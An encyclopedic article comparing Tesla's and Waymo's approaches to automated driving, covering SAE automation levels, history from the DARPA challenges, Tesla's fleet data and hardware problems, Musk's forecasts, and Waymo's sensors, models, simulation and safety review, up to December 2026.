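# How Tesla, Waymo and Other Firms Shaped Automated Driving and Its Safety Record

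## Levels of automation and a short history

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Many new cars are partly automated and can steer and hold their speed while the driver watches the road. Full automation, where nobody on board needs to watch anything, exists mainly as a taxi service in some American and Chinese cities. The two best-known firms in the field are Tesla, the American maker of electric cars, and Waymo, which began as a research project inside Google. They have taken almost opposite approaches to developing a driverless car, while most other carmakers have concentrated on helping the driver.

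### The six levels

Engineers and regulators sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued the scale in January 2014, and both the US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted it, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines driving as steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. It does not count deciding where to go. Engineers call another job fallback, which means acting when the system breaks down or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. The level depends on whether the person or the system does each job.

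| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | An ordinary car, with or without emergency braking |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver, at once | General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
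| 3 | System | System | Driver, after an alert or an obvious breakdown | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | System | A Waymo taxi |
| 5 | System, anywhere a person could drive | System | System | None exists |

SAE International rates a car above Level 0 only if it has a system that does some of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only for a moment, and the driver does all the driving before and after.

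At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the system gives an alert, and must notice an evident failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without an alert. German authorities approved Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in 2021 for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Cars with Level 3 systems are still very rare, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

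If a fault stops a Level 4 system from driving normally, the system must itself bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling on to the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Anyone on board is a passenger and may be asleep. The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* uses blunter labels for the levels, with "continual driver supervision necessary" for Level 2 and "human driving not needed to mitigate risk" for Level 4.

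SAE's 2021 edition uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but most people use it for Level 2 products too. The same edition advises against using "self-driving" and "autonomous" at all, because people apply the words to systems that need a driver's full attention. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), for example, is a Level 2 product.

### Almost every street, or one city

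Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is two levels of automation below a Waymo taxi, even though it works on motorways and city streets across whole countries and the taxi works only inside its service area.

Part of the explanation is that buyers also want to know where and when a system can drive, which its level doesn't specify. Every system below Level 5 is designed for particular roads, speeds, weather and areas, which engineers call its operational design domain. This domain varies independently of the level. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would be much harder to build. When Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in November 2026, their operational design domain shrank but their level stayed the same.

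A Level 2 system has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, so it cannot recognise some of them or warn the driver about them. The driver therefore has to watch every junction, including the great majority that the car will handle well, because nothing indicates which one it will mishandle. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must also detect the limits of their operating conditions and stay within them. SAE's definitions do not require this at Level 2, where the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on.

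A system that is excellent under a driver's supervision can still make far too many mistakes to drive without it. Waymo (2017) estimated that the average American driver would take nearly 300 years to cover 4 million miles, which is about 13,500 miles a year. If a car made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drove that much would see one roughly every nine months and might reasonably describe the car as nearly perfect. A thousand driverless cars with the same error rate and mileage would make between three and four dangerous mistakes a day, with nobody on board to correct them. The real number would be higher for a taxi fleet, because taxis cover far more miles than private cars.

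A system's level describes what its maker designed it to do, not how well it drives, so no test can establish the level. A prototype intended for Level 4 is a Level 4 system even while an employee sits behind the wheel, ready to brake. Similarly, a person using a Level 2 system remains the driver even if they stop paying attention. But a system that sometimes needs a remote employee to perform the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, whatever its maker intends. SAE International also rules out fractional levels such as "Level 2.5" and denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2.

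Under the standard, the same hardware and software can deliver features at several levels. The levels therefore differ in how they divide the work between person and machine, and the definitions leave open whether the software behind a Level 2 product could one day operate at Level 4.

A Level 2 car still depends on an attentive driver for safety, so carmakers fit driver monitoring systems. These use sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention and alerts to warn them if not. Some systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and others point a camera at the driver's eyes.

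### From the desert to December 2026

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, but no vehicle finished. A day later the agency announced another race, and in autumn 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in southern Nevada (DARPA, 2014). Stanford University's entry, Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes and won the $2 million prize.

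The Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California, added traffic. The vehicles had to merge, overtake, park and get through junctions among other cars, some with human drivers and some without. Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 to the qualifying event. Six vehicles finished the race. By DARPA's account, Carnegie Mellon University's Boss crossed the line first, after just over four hours, and Stanford's Junior came in 19 minutes later.

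Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited leading people from both of those teams. In October 2015, Tesla enabled Autopilot, a Level 2 system for lane keeping and speed control, through a software update to cars that customers already owned. Tesla's customers then supervised the system on the road, while Google tested prototypes with its own staff at the wheel.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. By November 2017 it had cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened a fully driverless robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. The term "robotaxi" also covers cars that carry paying passengers under automated control with a safety monitor, an employee who can intervene. Waymo extended its driverless service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.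 In October 2020, Tesla sent the first test version of Full Self-Driving for city streets to a small group of owners.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. The service began with 10 to 12 supervised Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

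At the start of December 2026, Waymo is still well ahead in driverless miles, having passed 200 million by August. Tesla announced 10 million on 2 December. Its fleet has more than 1,300 cars by a crowd-sourced count, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are lighter. Kothari notes that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million miles, so Tesla's start looks much faster, but also that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes supervised driving. An earlier headline for TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's unsupervised total at one million miles, when Waymo's was already 200 million. Rapid growth since then or the inclusion of supervised miles could explain the jump to 10 million. Tesla's robotaxis drove farther than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but nationally Waymo was driving seven times as far each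 week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after some had entered closed lanes and construction zones. The company then suspended freeway driving in all 15 of its American markets and recalled the software in more than 4,400 vehicles, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Its cars still run on city streets.

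Tesla and Waymo also have competitors. Motional, which Hyundai backs, began driverless rides on Uber's network in Las Vegas on 2 December. The Chinese firm Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, about twice Tesla's total in the crowd-sourced count. Walford describes a new actuarial study which projects that highly automated vehicles will remain a small share of private cars for the next decade. If so, most drivers will continue to use automation at Level 2.

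### Three views of the way forward

Tesla believes driver assistance can evolve into a driverless car. It sells the system to ordinary drivers, who supervise it, and uses data from their cars to improve the software, with the goal of leaving the driver nothing to do. This approach is attractive because customers pay for the product long before it is finished and use it on many kinds of roads that no test programme would reach.

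Waymo holds that a driverless system has to be designed as driverless from the start. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit" because supervision hides some of the problem. A person at the wheel may handle an unusual situation without noticing, so the developers never learn that the car would have got it wrong. In Waymo's view, a system matures only once it is solely responsible for the driving. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the firm with the longest head start.

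General Motors, Ford and Mercedes-Benz have mostly taken a third position, treating assistance as a useful product in its own right and deliberately limiting it. Their reason has more to do with people than with software. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising causes attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A carmaker that accepts this will restrict where the system works and check that the driver is still watching. However, carmakers do loosen these limits. Walford reported in November that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a system in some Californian cities this December that assists the driver throughout a journey. That system is much closer to Tesla's product than to cruise control.

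Much of the disagreement is about whether getting from Level 2 to Level 4 takes more of the same work. If mistakes keep getting rarer as data and computing power grow, Tesla's approach is cheaper and covers more roads. If the remaining mistakes are the ones that supervised driving hides, the approach will fall short of Level 4, and progress may stop when the car already seems finished to its owner.

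The firms also disagree about equipment and software. Tesla relies on cameras and end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Waymo adds radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and detailed maps made in advance, and it has a separate system check each planned path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios judged that Waymo's experience supports this argument but does not settle it, because fast progress in AI could still make a quicker approach possible.

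Both Tesla's consumer product and the limited systems depend on a human supervisor. Each improvement to a Level 2 car removes some mistakes but also gives the driver less to do. Whether the car and driver together become safer depends on which effect is larger, and there is no obvious way to work that out by reasoning alone.

Crash records ought to help with all of these questions, but the mileage needed to calculate crash rates is often missing. American rules require firms to report certain crashes of automated cars, but not how far the cars drove. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and it was the only driverless firm for which IIHS could calculate a crash rate in its study, which ran to 2024. The gaps in the data also contribute to a legal dispute over who should be held responsible for a crash when the car was steering, and whether regulators should approve such systems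 before they are sold or investigate after something goes wrong.

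## Tesla's case for turning driver assistance into a driverless car

Tesla sells cars that need a driver and hopes to make them driverless later. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the company has "millions of cars out there" that a software update will make fully self-driving, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call.

### Four premises

People drive mainly by sight, and engineers designed signs, lane markings and brake lights for human eyes. Musk reasons that cameras and a good enough neural network must therefore be able to do what eyes and a brain do. At Autonomy Day, a presentation to investors in April 2019, he called lidar "a fool's errand". Waymo disagrees, but if Musk is right, a driverless car needs only cameras and a computer, which are cheap enough to put in every car.

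Tesla gets data from the equipment in every car. Dangerous situations are rare, so a developer needs an enormous number of miles to see many of them. Customers had driven over six billion miles on FSD (Supervised) by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). If a hazard such as a mattress sliding off a lorry occurred once in ten million miles, six billion miles would contain about 600 cases, and Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles about 20.

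FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 2026). More than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in April 2026 that the company now emphasises FSD as the product and treats the car as only the "delivery mechanism" (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026).

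The last premise is that software updates improve cars already on the road. A car bought as a supervised one would then become driverless through an update. According to EVwire, Musk also described a fleet in 2024 to which owners could lend their cars, taking them back when they wanted and keeping most of the income.

These premises depend on one another. If cameras are not enough, the equipment is no longer cheap, and if the computer in an older car is too weak, no update will make it driverless. Tesla also has to assume that supervised driving can teach a car to drive unsupervised, which Waymo denies. Tesla can reasonably answer that each time a driver takes over, the company can get a recording of something the software may have done badly, followed by what the driver did instead. This answer is weaker when the driver corrects the car so early that nothing looks wrong, or when the software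 makes a mistake that happens to have no consequences.

### How customers' cars train the software

The first version of Tesla's Autopilot used a chip and image-recognition software from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. The two firms parted in July 2016, less than three months after a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Florida. Mobileye's management accused Tesla of pushing the technology beyond what it was designed for, while Tesla said Mobileye had objected to its plans to develop its own vision software. In October 2016, Tesla began fitting its cars with eight cameras and a more powerful computer, well before it had software that could make full use of them.

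Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, explained at Autonomy Day that a car cannot upload everything its cameras record, so Tesla's engineers send the fleet triggers, which are small programs that watch for a particular kind of moment. Some triggers respond when the driver brakes hard or takes over, or when the software detects an object in one video frame and loses it in the next. Others look for a specific thing. One of Karpathy's examples was a bicycle mounted on the back of a car, which a network may count as a separate cyclist. Engineers can collect a few such images, train a small classifier on them and use it to collect more from the fleet. Tesla's patent application *System and method for obtaining training data* describes a classifier that needs little extra computation because it works on the internal output of the network that the car is already running. The car sends the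 images to Tesla if the classifier's score passes a threshold.

Tesla also tests candidate software in what it calls shadow mode. The candidate runs in the background and makes predictions from the same camera images as the software in use, but it does not control the steering or brakes. Karpathy gave the example of predicting when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Video from a few seconds later shows whether it did, and the clips worth uploading are those where the prediction was wrong. Engineers can also compare the path the candidate would have taken with the one the human driver took. A difference is worth reviewing but is not necessarily an error, because two good drivers may handle the same junction differently.

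Next, the clips need labels. Labelling a cut-in is almost automatic, because once the other car has changed lane, a program can go back a few seconds in the video and mark that car as about to move. People at first drew most other labels by hand. Tesla later automated much of this work with large networks in its data centres. Unlike the computer in the car, these networks can take as long as they need and can use the later frames of a clip to work out what was happening in the earlier ones. If a cyclist disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side, for example, they can infer that the cyclist was behind the van in between.

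For years, Tesla used neural networks mainly to recognise what was around the car and relied on hand-written code for many driving decisions. Version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code for city streets with a network trained end to end to imitate human drivers. The network computes a path from the last few seconds of video. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average difference, over millions of clips, between its path and the one the human driver took next.

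In this kind of training, the network learns to copy what drivers do. A network that learns from average drivers will learn to roll through stop signs, so Tesla has to select examples of good driving. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their driving provides few examples of how to recover. A network that drifts slightly off course then encounters scenes unlike those it trained on, makes a larger error, and drifts further. Drivers' corrections supply some of the missing examples. Tesla also uses simulated driving, where the software can make mistakes safely.

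Tesla usually releases a new version to employees first, then to a small group of owners and finally to everyone with suitable hardware. These drivers' takeovers provide the next round of clips. Version 15 began to reach North American customers on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Tesla rates it 25 times better than the previous version at handling critical safety situations. That ratio means little without the underlying error rate, since a system could improve 25-fold and still need a driver.

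The same method led Tesla to stop fitting radar to North American Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021. Karpathy said the camera network had become so good at judging distance and speed that radar mostly added noise. For instance, radar could register a bridge over the road as a stationary obstacle, and the software then had to choose between the radar and camera readings.

### The computer in cars already sold

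The premise that software updates could make existing Teslas driverless has failed for about four million cars. In 2019 Tesla introduced a computer of its own design, Hardware 3 (HW3), and Musk assured buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In April 2026 he told investors that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD". By then Tesla had been building cars with HW3's successor, AI4 (also called Hardware 4), for about three years.

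The obstacle is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. A neural network's adjustable numbers are stored in memory, and the chip has to read them repeatedly while the car is driving. If, for example, the chip had to read the whole network ten times a second, AI4's bandwidth of 224 gigabytes per second would allow a network of about 22 gigabytes, while HW3's bandwidth of about 28 gigabytes per second would allow less than three. Musk said that the problem is especially bad for networks that produce their output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the one before.

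Tesla had advertised 68 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each HW3 chip. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said HW3's bandwidth was an eighth of AI4's, rather than the roughly one-third Tesla had planned, because of a fault in the chip's network controller, which was based on another company's design. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) notes that he did not say when Tesla discovered the fault. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), the company had previously said HW3 fell short because self-driving needed more computing power than expected. The difference between these explanations could matter in court, because thousands of owners are preparing claims.

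Tesla's remedy has shrunk over the year. In April, Musk offered owners who had bought FSD either a discount on a newer car or a new computer and cameras, which small workshops in large cities would install. In October, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about free upgrades, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. In December, Musk again offered a discount, along with the right to transfer the FSD package to a new Tesla, but announced no replacement computer. WinFuture cites an estimate that only about 300,000 HW3 owners bought the package.

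Updates have still improved HW3 cars for years. The cars now run "V14 Lite", which Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, described as a distilled version of the software for AI4. Distillation means training a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. But the hardware limits how much updates can improve older cars, and Tesla misjudged that limit for seven years. The affected cars are roughly 40% of the ten million Tesla has delivered.

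AI4 owners have better reason for hope, since Musk says that version 15 runs on their computer and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis already use the same software. But they too must wait, and their hardware is also ageing. In 2024, according to autoevolution, Tesla was still running software for the older HW3 computer on AI4 cars in emulation. The next chip, AI5, should have about ten times AI4's computing power and go into volume production around the second quarter of 2027.

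### From ten cars to eight cities

The robotaxi service is Tesla's best evidence that driver assistance can become driverless. It began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and Fortune (2025) described the cars a month later as "not fully self-driving". In California, where Tesla had a permit only for cars with a driver, its Bay Area service kept a person at the wheel. According to VectorShift's summary of Tesla's quarterly call, by October 2025 the Austin cars had covered more than 250,000 miles with no one in the driver's seat, and the Bay Area cars had covered a million miles with a driver.

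The service hardly grew over the next eight months. Tesla expanded it to Dallas and Houston in April. In June, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported 31 active cars across all markets, including seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Only 14 were unsupervised, down from a peak of 25 in late April. Texas had authorised 42 of Tesla's cars and 577 of Waymo's for driverless operation.

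On the following quarter's call, which AllMind transcribed, Musk told investors that Tesla was being cautious because injuring "even one person" would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down. He also said the fleet's mileage was growing by more than 10% a week. At that rate, it doubles about every seven weeks.

Tesla opened in three Florida cities in July, according to its shareholder letter (Tesla, 2026). By late August, Bonk reported, the Austin cars seemed to be running without monitors. On 3 September, Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The company announced its first million unsupervised miles that month and had reached about two million by the end of the month.

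The rise from two million to ten million miles by 2 December is plausible even if none of those miles were supervised. It works out to about 900,000 miles a week for nine weeks. Divided among the 1,300 cars in the latest crowd-sourced count, that is just under 100 miles per car per day, which a taxi can easily drive. The cars would have had to drive more than that in October, when the fleet was smaller. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) cites a Tesla safety report that describes all ten million miles as driverless.

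As of early December, the service runs in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla has more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), though some may not be carrying passengers yet. If that count is comparable to June's, Tesla's fleet has grown about fortyfold since then. Cybercabs serve Austin and Dallas and are due in Miami on 10 December. Musk said Las Vegas and Arizona would be next.

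Software that grew out of a Level 2 product now drives Model Ys through eight cities with nobody at the wheel. This is a real success for Tesla's approach, because Waymo had argued that improving driver assistance would not lead to a driverless car. But Tesla has also come to resemble Waymo, since its driverless cars stay inside set service areas. Musk told investors in April that customers' cars would get the feature gradually, as Tesla confirmed that each area was safe, and he cited complex junctions, poor road markings and bad weather as reasons. The claim that one system can drive anywhere therefore still applies only to the supervised product. For driverless cars, Tesla's advantage would have to be opening new areas faster and more cheaply than Waymo.

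The cars also still need human help. Musk said in December that Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and that the software to let owners do so is unfinished. Such help does not by itself rule out Level 4, as long as the car has already brought itself to a safe stop, but relying on Tesla's staff makes a Cybercab awkward to own. Tesla began taking orders by invitation in November, at $29,990 plus about $300 a month for the software, but owners can't use the car outside the service areas because nobody can drive it by hand. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that Musk expects Tesla itself to keep the vast majority of the fleet.

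### Musk's forecasts

Musk has predicted driverless Teslas for a decade, usually for the following year. In October 2026, Elluswamy told investors that customers' own cars would start driving unsupervised "somewhere around Q2 next year". Dow (2026) remarked in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the standard answer had been the end of next year.

Musk cut some of his targets before they fell due. He first wanted robotaxis to reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but that October he reduced the goal to eight to ten metropolitan areas, according to Longport. At Tesla's shareholder meeting the next month, he named Miami, Dallas, Phoenix and Las Vegas as the next cities, as Molla reported in *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla’s shareholder meeting*. Of those four, only Dallas had the service by June 2026. Tesla also promised at the meeting to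 start mass production of the Cybercab in April 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2025 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2025).

| When Musk spoke | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed. Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed. The service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars |
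| 2025 | By year's end, Austin will have 500 robotaxis and the Bay Area more than 1,000 | Missed. Electrek counted 16 and 5 active cars in June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas, and no safety drivers in large parts of Austin, by the end of the year | Expansion missed: Dallas and Houston opened in April 2026. Bonk reported apparently unsupervised driving across the Austin fleet in August |
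| November 2025 | Cybercab production from April 2026 | Met, at a very low initial rate |
| April 2026 | Version 15 by the end of 2026, or early 2027 at the latest | Met. Release began on 21 November |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | Postponed to about the second quarter of 2027 |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised service in "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026 | Two states, with under four weeks left |
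| December 2026 | Sale of "a few" Cybercabs this month | Open |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving will work "everywhere on Earth next year", with 99% confidence | Open |

The two predictions that came true were about starting production and releasing software, which are mostly under Tesla's control. Nearly all the failed ones depended on removing the human supervisor. Musk may simply be an optimist, but such forecasts can also slip for a technical reason. As a system's serious mistakes become rarer, it takes more driving to measure how often they happen. A small fleet will reveal a mistake that happens every 10,000 miles in a day. If the cars made one every ten million miles, Tesla's robotaxis would have shown about one so far. Musk told investors in April that "rigorous validation" was the limiting factor in expanding the service.

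The worldwide forecast for 2027 is by far the boldest of those still open, because Tesla now operates without drivers in eight cities in one country. Sky News Arabia's *ماسك يتوقع انتشار سيارات "تسلا" ذاتية القيادة عالميا في 2027* (2026) reports that Musk made availability depend on regulators' approval, so he could be right about the software even in places where nobody is allowed to use it. The second-quarter target is easier to check. It concerns cars that customers already own, and if Tesla meets it even in a few cities, a software update will for the first time have done what Musk has promised since 2016.

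## Waymo's case for building a driverless system from the start

Google also planned at first to sell driver assistance. It expected a freeway system to get it to market quickly, according to remarks by John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, reported in Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. The company gave up the plan after lending its cars to employees.

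### The commuters who stopped watching

By autumn 2012, the project's engineers thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on for the rest of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera in the car was recording them.

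The volunteers loved it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they soon stopped watching the road. One man, travelling at 65 mph, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone. Others texted or put on make-up, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, which adds that the trial lasted only a few weeks. Krafcik said in 2019 that Google shut the project down after an employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, Business Insider reported. (He dated these events to 2013.)

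Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but its engineers doubted that a distracted person could take over in time. Waymo's account cites a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 500 metres in 17 seconds. Even a driver who has taken the wheel may not know what the surrounding cars are doing. The company also wanted to help people who cannot drive at all, which driver assistance does not do.

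The trial was short and informal, and Waymo's account gives no figures for how often people looked away. It also does not mention any alert for drivers who did, so the trial reveals little about newer systems that watch the driver's eyes. However, ordinary customers would probably not have done better, since these drivers worked for the company, had promised in writing to pay attention and knew about the camera.

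### The "false summit"

The trial convinced Google that people are poor supervisors, but Waymo's "false summit" argument of August 2026 would apply even if every driver watched the road perfectly.

Waymo is concerned that supervisors may "unconsciously smooth over" unusual situations, and that a better supervisor hides more of the software's weaknesses. Developers can simulate what the car would have done without the supervisor, as Waymo does. But if the supervisor slowed down for a van that was beginning to pull out, the developers have to guess how the van would have responded to a car that kept going.

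Waymo's own history shows that supervised miles are useful, so the company can argue only that they are not enough. It tested with employees at the wheel for years before removing them, and it still starts in new cities with people driving. Until recently, it also relied heavily on recordings of human driving to train its software. Tesla could agree that supervised miles are not enough, since its robotaxis now collect driverless miles too. But Waymo also thinks a driverless car needs safeguards that a product with a human supervisor can do without, and it has built its system around them.

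### From sensors to a planned path

Waymo's sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras. The new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors, and Waymo (2026) says the higher resolution means fewer cameras can cover the car's full surroundings.

Cameras can read signs and traffic light colours. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings and works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar measures the speed of objects and can detect them through heavy rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better in training when all three worked together than when engineers removed one or more. Tesla disputes that a car needs the extra sensors.

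The car also has an HD map, which Waymo treats as one more input. The map helps when visibility is poor or a junction is complicated. It also saves computing power, because it already shows where the lanes and signals should be, so the car can focus its processing on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. An automated system keeps the map up to date.

In its early years, Waymo processed all this information with many specialised programs. One detected pedestrians, another tracked cars and a third recognised when a light turned green. This arrangement became hard to maintain as the programs multiplied. Engineers also had to decide in advance what each program should pass on to the next. If the pedestrian detector reported only a position and a speed, for example, the planning software could not take into account that the person was looking at a phone.

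Waymo now uses a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the main one, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It is fast enough for immediate reactions.
- The vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images with the help of general knowledge about the world. It is slower and judges distances less well.
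- The world decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The fast encoder may find enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to take another route. Waymo also cites a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash scene. But it later recalled its whole fleet, in November 2026, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

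The parts of Waymo's model exchange long lists of numbers that people cannot easily interpret, and Waymo can train all the parts together. If the car brakes too late in training, the correction can adjust both the part that interprets the sensors and the part that plans the path. In this respect, Waymo's system is closer to Tesla's end-to-end learning than one might expect from the firms' public argument. Unlike Tesla's system, Waymo's model also has to produce an explicit description of the scene, including objects, their properties and the layout of the road, which other software can check.

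A separate safety layer uses this kind of information to check every path the model proposes, and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. Waymo regards this layer as essential because it's hard to work out why a large neural network chose a particular path. The layer may be less effective against perception errors than against bad plans. If the model fails to detect a cyclist and the safety layer relies on the model's list of objects, the layer won't block a path that would hit the cyclist. Waymo calls the layer independent but has not explained how much sensor processing it does itself.

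### Simulation and the critic

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and its software drives tens of billions in simulation. The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording of a real incident, such as a car cutting across three freeway lanes, to test how new software would respond. This works for the first moment or so. But if the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded traffic behind doesn't react and may drive straight through the simulated car, so the replay can no longer show whether braking was a good idea.

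In closed-loop simulation, other vehicles react to what the software does. The car behind may brake or change lane, and the software must then respond. Waymo can therefore train the software by trial and error, rewarding good driving and penalising bad, without endangering anyone. Its simulator can also take a real scene and change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users, generating artificial camera and lidar data to match. The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. If simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the software will learn to drive too aggressively.

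Tesla can look for mistakes in the moments when a driver takes over, but Waymo's passengers cannot take over, so Waymo trained a model called the Critic to find bad driving in its logs. The Critic flags anything from a broken traffic law to an uncomfortable turn. Engineers then generate a better response for each flagged case, add these responses to the training data and test the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone.

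Waymo uses a Critic so that the driving software is not "grading its own homework". But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model is wrong about some kind of situation, the simulator may portray it inaccurately and the Critic may not detect the problem. Waymo also uses reports from passengers and the public, which are a useful check because they come from outside the system.

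For all three, Waymo also trains a large "teacher" model first, then distils it into a smaller "student", much as Tesla did for its older computers. The teacher is too big to run in a car or to use for hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

### Deciding that the software is ready

Waymo starts in a new city with people at the wheel. Before its planned launch in Germany, for instance, it was to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Entering a new country can take years, and Waymo does not expect its first passengers in Toronto until 2028.

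Waymo then has to decide when to remove the drivers. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that it uses the same review for new areas, new vehicles and software updates that affect safety. The review aims to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, lists the twelve criteria the company applies.

To test how well the new software avoids collisions that somebody else starts, engineers run it through simulated conflicts and compare it with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a harder test than a comparison with average drivers, who are sometimes tired or on the phone. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so good results with cars should not make up for bad results with cyclists. For another criterion, engineers predict how many collisions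 of each severity the software will have per million miles, using near misses and simulated outcomes in the estimate. They then compare the estimate with a human benchmark adjusted for the conditions.

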